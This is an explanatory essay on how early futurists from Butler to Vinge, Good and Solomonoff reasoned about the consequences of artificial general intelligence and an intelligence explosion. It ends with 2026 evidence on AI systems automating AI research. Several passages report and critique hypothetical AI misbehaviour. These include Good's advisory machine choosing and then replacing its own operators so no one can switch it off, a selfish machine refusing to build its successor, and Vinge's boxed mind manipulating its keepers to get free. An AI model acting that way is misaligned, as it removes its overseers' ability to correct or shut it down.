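# How Early Futurists Tried to Foresee the Philosophical and Ideological Consequences of Artificial General Intelligence

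## The early futurists and what they tried to foresee

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The term came into use only around 2000, but from 1863 onwards a few writers and scientists tried to work out how such machines would affect society, ethics and people's beliefs. The earliest reasoned from steam engines and pocket watches, and those writing in the 1950s from a handful of room-sized computers.

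Many early futurists had more than AGI in mind. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers mostly prefer the word superintelligence, for a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Good's definition is slightly stricter because it covers every intellectual activity. A machine of ordinary human ability would meet neither definition, but Good thought the gap was small. He guessed that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. That guess helps explain why early texts move so easily from machines as clever as us to far cleverer ones.

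### The people

The English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand, where he wrote for *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, he got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", in which he asked what creature would succeed humans as ruler of the earth and answered that people were building it themselves. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

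Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had helped found the theory of computing, gave two radio talks on thinking machines to a general audience in 1951. He was then at the University of Manchester.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. That work led to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began to write and lecture on the social and ethical effects of cybernetics soon after the war. His clearest statement on machines that learn is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which he adapted for the journal *Science* from a lecture to fellow scientists.

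Good was a statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He first set out his ideas on the subject at length in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, while he was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. IBM published the text as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The better-known 1965 paper is mostly a theory of how brains store meaning, with a few pages on what a machine built on that theory would bring about. He returned to the subject in 1970 and again in 1982, when he suggested that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics.

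Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) for general readers. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and published science fiction. In a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear and human forecasting fails.

The extropians were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Their mailing list started in 1991. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, writes that the list hosted hundreds of discussions in which subscribers proposed ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians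 know less about them than about what Butler thought in 1863.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build artificial brains in hardware. He came to expect a political split, and eventually a war, over whether to build "artilects", his term for machines vastly more intelligent than people. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was a doctoral student in London when he wrote *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), a paper on how philosophers could be useful. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found a small institute devoted to superintelligence in 2000 and published *Creating Friendly AI*, on the design of a machine's goals, in 2001.

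These people were more aware of one another than their scattered dates suggest. Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* by name. Wiener complained that the public had dismissed Butler's warning in the mistaken belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In his 1959 paper, Good mentions something Wiener had told him. Muehlhauser arranged the texts by date and concluded that the ideas had developed gradually as people passed them on, rather than coming all at once from a few great men.

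Hardly any of the early futurists who wrote about thinking machines forecast for a living. By the 1960s, professional futurists at places such as the RAND Corporation in California and the Hudson Institute near New York were selling studies of the future to governments and companies. *The Futurists* (Toffler, 1972) collects writings from this wider field, including pieces by the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Kenneth Boulding, on subjects such as the economics of a planet with limited resources and a society organised around information. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good worked mostly outside that world, with no clients, no agreed method and nobody checking their results later. They wrote about thinking machines because their own work, or in Butler's case his reading, had led them there. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed that someone start an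 association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

### Four claims in one breath

In a typical passage, these authors make up to four claims: that the machine is possible, that it will come by some date, that certain things will follow, and that people should do something about it now. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and doubt another.

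Alan Turing gave his lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* in 1951 on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. A panel of regulars, including the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, debated each guest's talk. Turing spent most of the lecture disputing the saying that you cannot make a machine to think for you. He argued that a fairly simple machine could become a capable one through something like schooling. It would keep ordered records of the situations it had met, what it had done and how things had turned out, and use them to choose better next time.

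In the closing passage, he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were a real possibility, and to consider the consequences. He thought people would object strongly unless they had become much more religiously tolerant since Galileo's day. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs, probably wrongly, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. They would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage people would have to expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

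In this passage Turing assumes that thinking machines are possible, having argued for it in the rest of the lecture. He does not say when the first one will arrive, and "before long" refers only to the time it would then take to overtake people. Nearly everything else in the passage is a claim about consequences. He does not advise anyone to build the machines, ban them or prepare for them.

Turing gave no date in the *Heretical Theory*, but he did in his other talk of that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May as part of a series by five British computing pioneers. He called the danger of machines surpassing people remote but not astronomically so, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. The argument in the *Heretical Theory* does not depend on this estimate.

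The weak step in that argument is Turing's move from "cleverer than us" to "in control", which he made with only a "therefore" and which does not depend on the date. Machines could be immortal and talk to one another without ruling anybody, and in the May talk he had mentioned that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Good supplied some of the missing reasoning in 1970. He pointed out that a machine that gives advice could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Nobody would then be left to turn it off. This is a story about how control might pass, and it assumes a machine that wants to stay on, but it gives critics something definite to attack.

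Some readers doubt that Turing was forecasting. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, holds that he was following Butler in poking fun at people who feared runaway machines. His joke that the pig or the rat might equally supersede people supports that reading. Whether he was joking matters less for his argument than for what he believed, since a reason is equally good whether or not it is offered seriously. Wiener thought Butler's prediction deserved a serious defence.

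### Forecasts with a date and forecasts with an "if"

The most useful of these distinctions is between a timing forecast, or a claim about when a technology will arrive, and a conditional forecast, or a claim about what will follow if it arrives, whatever the date. Good combined the two in one sentence of his 1965 conclusions. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need make, because it would set off an intelligence explosion, his name for the runaway progress he expected once machines could design better machines.

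Good thought the machine had a better than even chance of arriving by 2000, and that if it arrived, an explosion would almost certainly follow. The machine did not arrive by then, which counts against his first estimate, though a single miss cannot refute a probability of, say, 0.6. The missed date gives almost no evidence about the second estimate, so critics are wrong to treat it as a refutation of the explosion.

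Separating conditional forecasts from timing forecasts gives their authors protection they have not fully earned. A forecast that names a year can be proved wrong when that year passes, but a conditional forecast about ultraintelligent machines cannot be tested until one exists. It can therefore survive any number of failed dates without anyone learning whether it is true. In the meantime, a sceptic can look for weaker versions of the condition that have already come about.

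In 1960 Wiener declined to say when a machine would play master-level chess, since he was no chess expert, and reported only that friends working on the problem had a date in mind. But he was firm that if people start a machine that works too fast for them to step in before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His evidence was IBM's checkers (draughts) program, which learned from the record of its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. One board game is a small sample, but the program had actually surpassed its maker in one respect, and Butler had no such example in 1863.

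The futurists' recommendations did not depend closely on predicted dates either. Good argued in 1970 that even if the machine had only a small chance of coming soon, its effects would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to discuss them. Futurists who agreed about the consequences could also disagree about what to do. Butler and Moravec both expected machines to outdo people, but they differed over what other dangers people faced. Butler ended his letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine and conceding that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten our existence but wanted to hurry towards them anyway, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid would come, and only a large and capable culture would survive it.

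### What kind of consequence

The early texts rarely separate the different kinds of claims they make about what will follow. Some claims are technical and concern how the machines will behave. Wiener's central point, for example, is that as machines learn, their designers lose track of how they reach their conclusions and may understand a mistake only after it has done its damage. An engineer can study that problem without holding any view about what makes a good life.

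Other forecasts are social. In his 1959 lecture, Good predicted that once machines took over the problems of science and technology, people would no longer need to work. Whether that happens depends on wages, laws and owners as well as on what the machines can do, so someone might foresee the technology correctly and still be wrong about jobs.

Ethical consequences are new questions about what people ought to do. In 1965, Good asked whether a machine might feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether its owners should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it is obsolete. In 1970 he imagined that machines had replaced humanity. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world", busy and complicated but with nobody there to find it interesting. He gave this world a value of zero and ranked it above societies in which most people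 live in misery for the comfort of a few, because he thought those societies had negative value. No observation could confirm such a forecast, so readers can only check Good's reasoning and decide whether they share his values.

Ideological consequences are changes in what people believe and band together for. The fullest example is De Garis's forecast of two hostile camps, the Cosmists, who want artilects, and the Terrans, who oppose them. Turing's remark about Galileo is an early example, since it implies that some people would resist thinking machines as a heresy, whatever the machines did. Forecasts of this kind are the hardest to make by reasoning alone, because they depend on how millions of people will react to something none of them has seen, and a well-known forecast may change that reaction.

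As of late 2026, some of what they imagined exists. The leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples and from reward. They converse, translate, and write prose and software, and they can complete programming jobs on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. At the companies that make them, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, with people still in charge. The methods for making them act as their makers intend are still unreliable, which would not have surprised Wiener. Good expected a huge neural network that was skilled with language and taught partly by reinforcement, and much of the design matches his prediction. It does not include the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect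 the neurons. No company has released a machine that far surpasses the cleverest people at everything, so his ultraintelligent machine is still hypothetical. Whether AGI is also hypothetical depends on how strictly one reads "about the full range".

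## Deducing consequences from a definition of a smarter machine

I. J. Good derived the intelligence explosion from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and a few premises about how the world works, without using trend lines or surveys of experts. Anyone who reasons this way can rely on a premise without noticing it, and Good does so in his best-known paragraph.

### From a machine lizard to an explosion

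Three years before that paragraph, Good argued for an intelligence explosion on different grounds in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years went into the human form, and he took this to mean that most of the difficulty lies at the beginning. He concluded that the engineers' main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard cannot play draughts.

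From there he expected the work to get easier. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. For a small percentage more, they would get "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any previous development in any science, a milder claim than most later writers have had in mind.

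The lizard step assumes that the time evolution took shows how hard the job is for engineers. Good's own essay gives a reason to doubt this. Computers in 1962 could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but nobody could make one do what a lizard does, so engineers were evidently not going to follow evolution's order. The claim that the step from baby to Newton would take little further work also has little support. In another note, Good considered whether a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, among them that a bigger head would make us top-heavy.

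He also allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, though he considered it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, machines would be "fantastically useful" for looking things up, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration by gifted human standards. The main hope of an intelligence explosion, he thought, would then lie in specially bred men and women.

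Good also derived social consequences. Medicine would make great advances every month, and the elimination of disease would leave the world with too many people. Cheap robots, with their "brains" mostly housed in the main machines, would put people out of work. The machines would then have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had caused. He suggested that people would accept the advice if it was sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

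Only the claim about medicine comes close to following from the premises, since medical research is largely intellectual work. The claim about overpopulation also assumes that people keep having as many children when death rates fall, and in most countries they have had fewer. Unemployment, like the end of work he had forecast in 1959, depends on more than what the machines can do.

Good's boldest deduction was about world government. He argued that machines could exchange information so much faster than a human committee that they might as well count as a single machine. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he thought, they would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together". But machines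 built by rival governments might have rival aims, and then better communication would only help them fight. If they did side with each other over the states that built them, it is hard to see how the United Nations would keep control of the combined machine.

Good noticed that his scheme relies on machines being motivated. He anticipated the objection that a machine cannot be motivated because it feels neither pleasure nor pain, and answered that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated and that machines might turn out to have feelings anyway. He also saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

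### What the 1965 definition yields

In 1965 Good dropped the lizard analogy and argued directly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and he concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow.

The first step is sound. People built the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design something better than they could, and therefore better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made this reasoning explicit in *The Singularity*, a paper on Good's argument, and added that if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines should follow.

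Good compared the machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could be cleverer than any engineer alive and still design computers more slowly than the thousands of engineers who made it.

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, addressed this twenty years later in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which listed future milestones in AI. One was a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability, and the next was a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community. He thought they would be about ten years apart, and that the second would be reached by copying the first. Training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but its owners could copy its memory into the next one for very little, and ten thousand copies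 would do the work of the community.

People who retell Good's argument usually leave out his claim that humanity needed an intelligence explosion, and soon. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Without defending this claim, he went straight on to say that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain. His 1962 essay gives the claim little support either, since the overpopulation and unemployment he discussed there were problems the machines would cause.

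The other missing part is a condition on his claim about the last invention, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage at the start of his paper but stops just before this clause.

Good's condition that the machine be docile matters because nothing in his definition implies docility. A machine can surpass everyone at every intellectual activity and be obedient, indifferent or hostile. The condition is also close to circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already on their side. Whoever builds the first one therefore has to get its aims right beforehand, without its help. Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) did much to popularize the idea of the singularity, quoted Good's condition in full but thought Good had avoided the worst of the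 problem. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a fair reply to a reader who finds the word "docile" reassuring, but it is an analogy and does not prove that docility is impossible.

### How much harder each design gets

"Even better" doesn't specify how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. An explosion happens only if the improvements keep coming quickly. An invented example with simple numbers shows how much depends on the size of each improvement and the time it takes.

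Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes 2 years to design its successor, and each generation designs twice as fast as the one before. Suppose also that each new design is *h* times as hard as the last, because the easiest improvements are made first. Each design then takes *h*/2 times as long as the previous one.

| Difficulty factor | 1st design | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Time for all designs |
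|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | about a day and a half | never more than 4 years |
| *h* = 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years for the first ten |
| *h* = 3 | 2 years | 3 years | 4½ years | 6¾ years | about 77 years | about 227 years for the first ten |

With *h* = 1, any number of generations fits into 4 years. With *h* = 1.5 the limit is 8 years, and with *h* = 1.9 it is 40. Once *h* reaches 2, the total time has no limit, because the problems get harder exactly as fast as the machines get better. With *h* = 3, progress slows down.

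The definition is compatible with every row of the table. When Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, he assumed without argument that *h* is small. His milder claim of 1962 is safer. With *h* = 2 the machines still double their speed every 2 years, so after 20 years they design about a thousand times as fast as the first one did. That would probably be faster than any science has ever advanced, even without runaway growth.

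Chalmers traces the idea to Solomonoff and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In that version, computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work, so once AIs do the work, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. Chalmers points out that speed and intelligence could each grow without the other. But if each machine could make another that was both twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and the process never stopped, there would be infinitely many generations within four years. He adds that the laws of physics would stop it.

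Solomonoff built his model from economics, and it is worth following because the assumption about difficulty is visible in it. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines along with people, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Let *R* be the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The first equation means that money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the value of a dollar every four years, roughly the rate he observed in 1985. Together the equations give

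$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R.$$

In exponential growth, a quantity increases at a rate proportional to its size. Here the rate is proportional to the square of *c*, so each doubling takes less time than the last and *c* reaches infinity at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price (*R* = 1), that date comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21, a delay of only some 17 years.

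Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are no longer valid. He settled instead on a growth factor of at least 100 in 11 years. He worried most about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, which it had done only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that beyond the technologies already in sight, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

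That faith amounts to assuming *h* = 1. In his second equation, a community of a given size improves computing by the same percentage each year, however much it has already improved, so every doubling takes the same amount of research. Solomonoff did not try any other assumption. If instead each doubling takes *h* times as much research as the one before, there is an infinity point only if *h* is below 2. Growth is exponential when *h* is exactly 2 and slower than exponential when it is above 2. This is the same threshold as in the table, even though this model includes money, prices and a workforce.

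Chalmers tried to state the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step is wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines, stops capable designers from using their abilities.

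The step from AI to AI+ requires people to make the first AI by a method they can easily improve. Human reproduction does not seem to be such a method, since "if we have better sex", Chalmers remarked, it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more exact copy would not be smarter. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look improvable.

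The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on an assumption that Good had left unstated. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It fails if, say, a 10 per cent gain in one generation produces 5 per cent in the next, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. The gains would continue for ever, but the machines' intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

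Chalmers's defence is that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing gave us the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This defence is weak, because Turing also had training, colleagues and a problem that was ready to be solved, and comparing two designers at one moment cannot settle whether the next design will be harder than the last. Chalmers has a stronger argument that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. He thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be people or the machines choosing not to go on, as Good's selfish machine would.

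Yudkowsky later took up the same gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treated Good's paragraph as a claim about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence one gets by using existing intelligence to create it, and called the subject an open problem.

Solomonoff drew a social consequence from his growth factor of 100. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space rockets, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and computers. He reasoned that a scientific community a hundred times as large might produce that much in a single year. People had spent decades considering how best to use nuclear energy and, in his view, had still not done well. Even perfectly docile machines could therefore cause trouble by making discoveries faster than people can learn to use them well. This assumes that a hundred times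 as many researchers would make a hundred times as many discoveries. Solomonoff later suspected that the machines would make far more, because the parts of one large machine can share their thoughts in a way that separate scientists cannot, but they would make fewer if discoveries get harder.

### Forecasting past the explosion

Vinge accepted the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence and concluded that our models could not predict what would follow. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because all our models of society come from watching beings of human intelligence, and something else would then be driving events. Part of his evidence came from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do. They felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once seemed millions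 of years away and now seemed close. On what would happen a month or two after the event, he had "only analogies to point to".

Good had come close to this in 1965. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also expected an intelligence explosion to transform society in an unimaginable way.

The writers' wall is poor evidence that no one can forecast life after the singularity. A novelist needs characters readers can follow, and may well give up on a future that a forecaster could still describe in outline. Vinge did not quite believe in the wall either, since his essay is full of predictions, though many are about the time before the singularity. He predicted that machines would take over increasingly high-level work, that ideas would spread faster, and that a government banning the research would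 only ensure that someone else got there first.

Another deduction concerns the moment of transition. Vinge argued that it would be impossible to keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years, or two or three minutes for the masters, the readers could surely offer "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this kind of machine weakly superhuman, because it is an ordinary mind running fast, and we can predict it by asking what we would do ourselves. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of experience.

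But Vinge also made claims about what would come after the singularity. Strongly superhuman beings would communicate at widely varying speeds, and pieces of a self could be copied and merged. Some minds of human ability might survive as components of larger ones. The era could be "pretty bad", and the usual ideas of good and evil would ultimately not fit it. If all our present models must be discarded, so must these claims. Vinge can keep them only by weakening the limit on prediction, so that some broad features of a superintelligent world are predictable but the details are not. That position is more believable, but it means that forecasters cannot use the singularity as a reason to stop work.

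Solomonoff had expected nearly the opposite. He thought very intelligent machines would make the future easier to foresee, because they would have better models of society and more computing power to run them. He listed limits, including that a published prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. But Vinge was asking what people could foresee, while Solomonoff was asking what the machines could.

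The strongest reply to Vinge is that one can often predict what an agent will achieve without predicting how. A beginner playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's next move but can safely predict that the champion will win. Chalmers applied this idea to superintelligence, which he called AI++, and argued that what happens in a world with AI++ may largely depend on what it values. If people who value scientific progress build machines that also value it, and those machines build successors that do too, one should expect a great deal of scientific progress, whatever methods the machines use.

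To use this reply, the forecaster has to know the machine's goals. The chess champion's goal is clear from the rules of the game and a lifetime of wanting to win. A machine's goals depend on what its designers managed to put into it, which, as Wiener had warned, may not be what they wanted. The goals must also survive many rounds of redesign, and Chalmers wrote only that one generation's values "may well" constrain the next. He also conceded that crediting such systems with values at all might be a kind of anthropomorphism. Even a correct forecast of the goal leaves out the side effects. A machine whose highest goal was scientific progress might achieve it in ways that were very bad for the people living nearby, and a forecaster who ignored its methods would miss the part those people cared about. The reply therefore recovers some conditional forecasts, of the form "if it wants this, expect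 more of this", including Good's clause about docility.

### AI research done by AI in 2026

Good had to argue from a definition that a machine could design machines, but we can now observe what machines do. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

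The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the research and development on models at Anthropic, the American company that makes it. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people supervising. So these systems, which nobody would call ultraintelligent, already do part of the work of designing their successors. Chalmers had noted that the recursive process could in principle begin below human level. People can therefore ask whether an intelligence explosion has started without waiting for Good's machine.

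AI models are very good at repeating research and are improving at research judgement. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a success rate on this test of roughly 20 per cent in 2024 and nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real projects, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

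Invention is harder for recent AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an experiment in which models had to discover a new training technique unaided. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a paper that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result from a single comparison, but it tests the ability that Good's argument depends on, which is finding improvements that the designers have not already found. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity at once and so excludes machines with uneven abilities, but real systems have turned out to be uneven. A model that can prove a hard theorem may still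 be mediocre at inventing training methods.

In the invented example above, each generation designs twice as fast as the last. In an August 2026 risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, even with Claude writing most of its code.

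One reason is that some of the work has not sped up. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people checking code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, under which the part of a job that nobody has accelerated limits the speed of the whole. If human checking makes up a tenth of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, the job gets only ten times faster. An intelligence explosion would then have to wait until people stopped checking, and they have good reasons to continue while the machines' aims remain uncertain.

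The trend in task length looks more like the top row of the table. The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. A low *h* would shorten the intervals in this way. But AI companies were also spending much more on chips and staff over the same period, which would shorten the intervals even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. Because no curve has yet flattened, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall. But with spending rising this fast, progress could be getting harder for some time before the curves showed it.

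Experts disagree about what to make of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the next, and that attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains without big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps, and called the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Because the claim is only that this could happen, an expert with only a little doubt about *h* could agree with it.

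Nobody outside the companies can currently estimate *h*. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that the companies do not systematically report how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments.

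## Reasoning from analogies and stories

I. J. Good could not deduce from his definition how people and ultraintelligent machines would get along. Other early futurists approached that question by comparing the machines to familiar things: a new species, a slave, a genie or a child. Or they made up a story and worked out how it would end.

The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the familiar case in an analogy the base and the unfamiliar one the target. In their example, the base is a plumbing system and the target is an electric circuit. Pressure drives water through a pipe as voltage drives current through a wire, and a narrow pipe limits the flow as a resistor limits the current. Someone who knows that more pressure makes more water flow can guess that more voltage makes more current flow. They call such a guess a candidate inference. If the target lies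 in the future, the guess is a forecast.

The forecaster then has to look for a difference that spoils the inference. Water pours out of a cut pipe, but current stops in a cut wire, so anyone who reasoned from water to electricity and expected the wire to leak would be wrong. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that the relations have to match but the parts need not look alike, so Butler's analogy does not fail just because a steam engine looks unlike a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes most such arguments as inductive, meaning that the similarities support the conclusion to varying degrees but do not guarantee it.

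Analogies do help forecasters with smaller questions. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When experts thought of similar cases and matched the outcomes of those cases to the possible outcomes of the new conflict, 46 per cent of the forecasts were right. The figure was 60 per cent for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody has direct experience of anything much like the arrival of a superior intelligence. Butler did try two analogies, but they led to conflicting conclusions.

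### Butler's machines as a species and as limbs

When Butler wrote to The Press in 1863, Darwin's *Origin of Species* was less than four years old. Butler compared the development of machines to the evolution of life. Machines have ancestors, he argued, from the lever up to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. People shape machines by keeping the useful ones, as natural selection shapes species. Some machines, like some animals, have rudimentary organs, useless leftovers from an ancestor. Machines can also shrink over generations, as some vertebrates did. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

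Butler added that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people were daily giving them more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought we might even be better off, because we treat our animals kindly on the whole, and machines would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young.

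Butler saw that this comfort would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own and no longer depended on people. He found it hard to imagine steam engines courting, but he noted that machines already helped to make machines. Horses have since become an example of a domestic animal that stopped being useful. Once farmers and hauliers had tractors and lorries, they kept far fewer horses, however fond of them they were.

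A bigger difference is how selection works. Animals that leave more offspring spread whether or not they are useful to another species, but machines spread only if people want them. The development of machines is therefore closer to breeding by farmers than to natural selection, and farmers have bred cows to be easy to handle, not to take control. Butler's best defence is his observation, which has little to do with biology, that every day more people were tending machines or devoting their lives to improving them. Each owner may gain from a better machine, but their separate decisions can still add up to a dependence that nobody chose.

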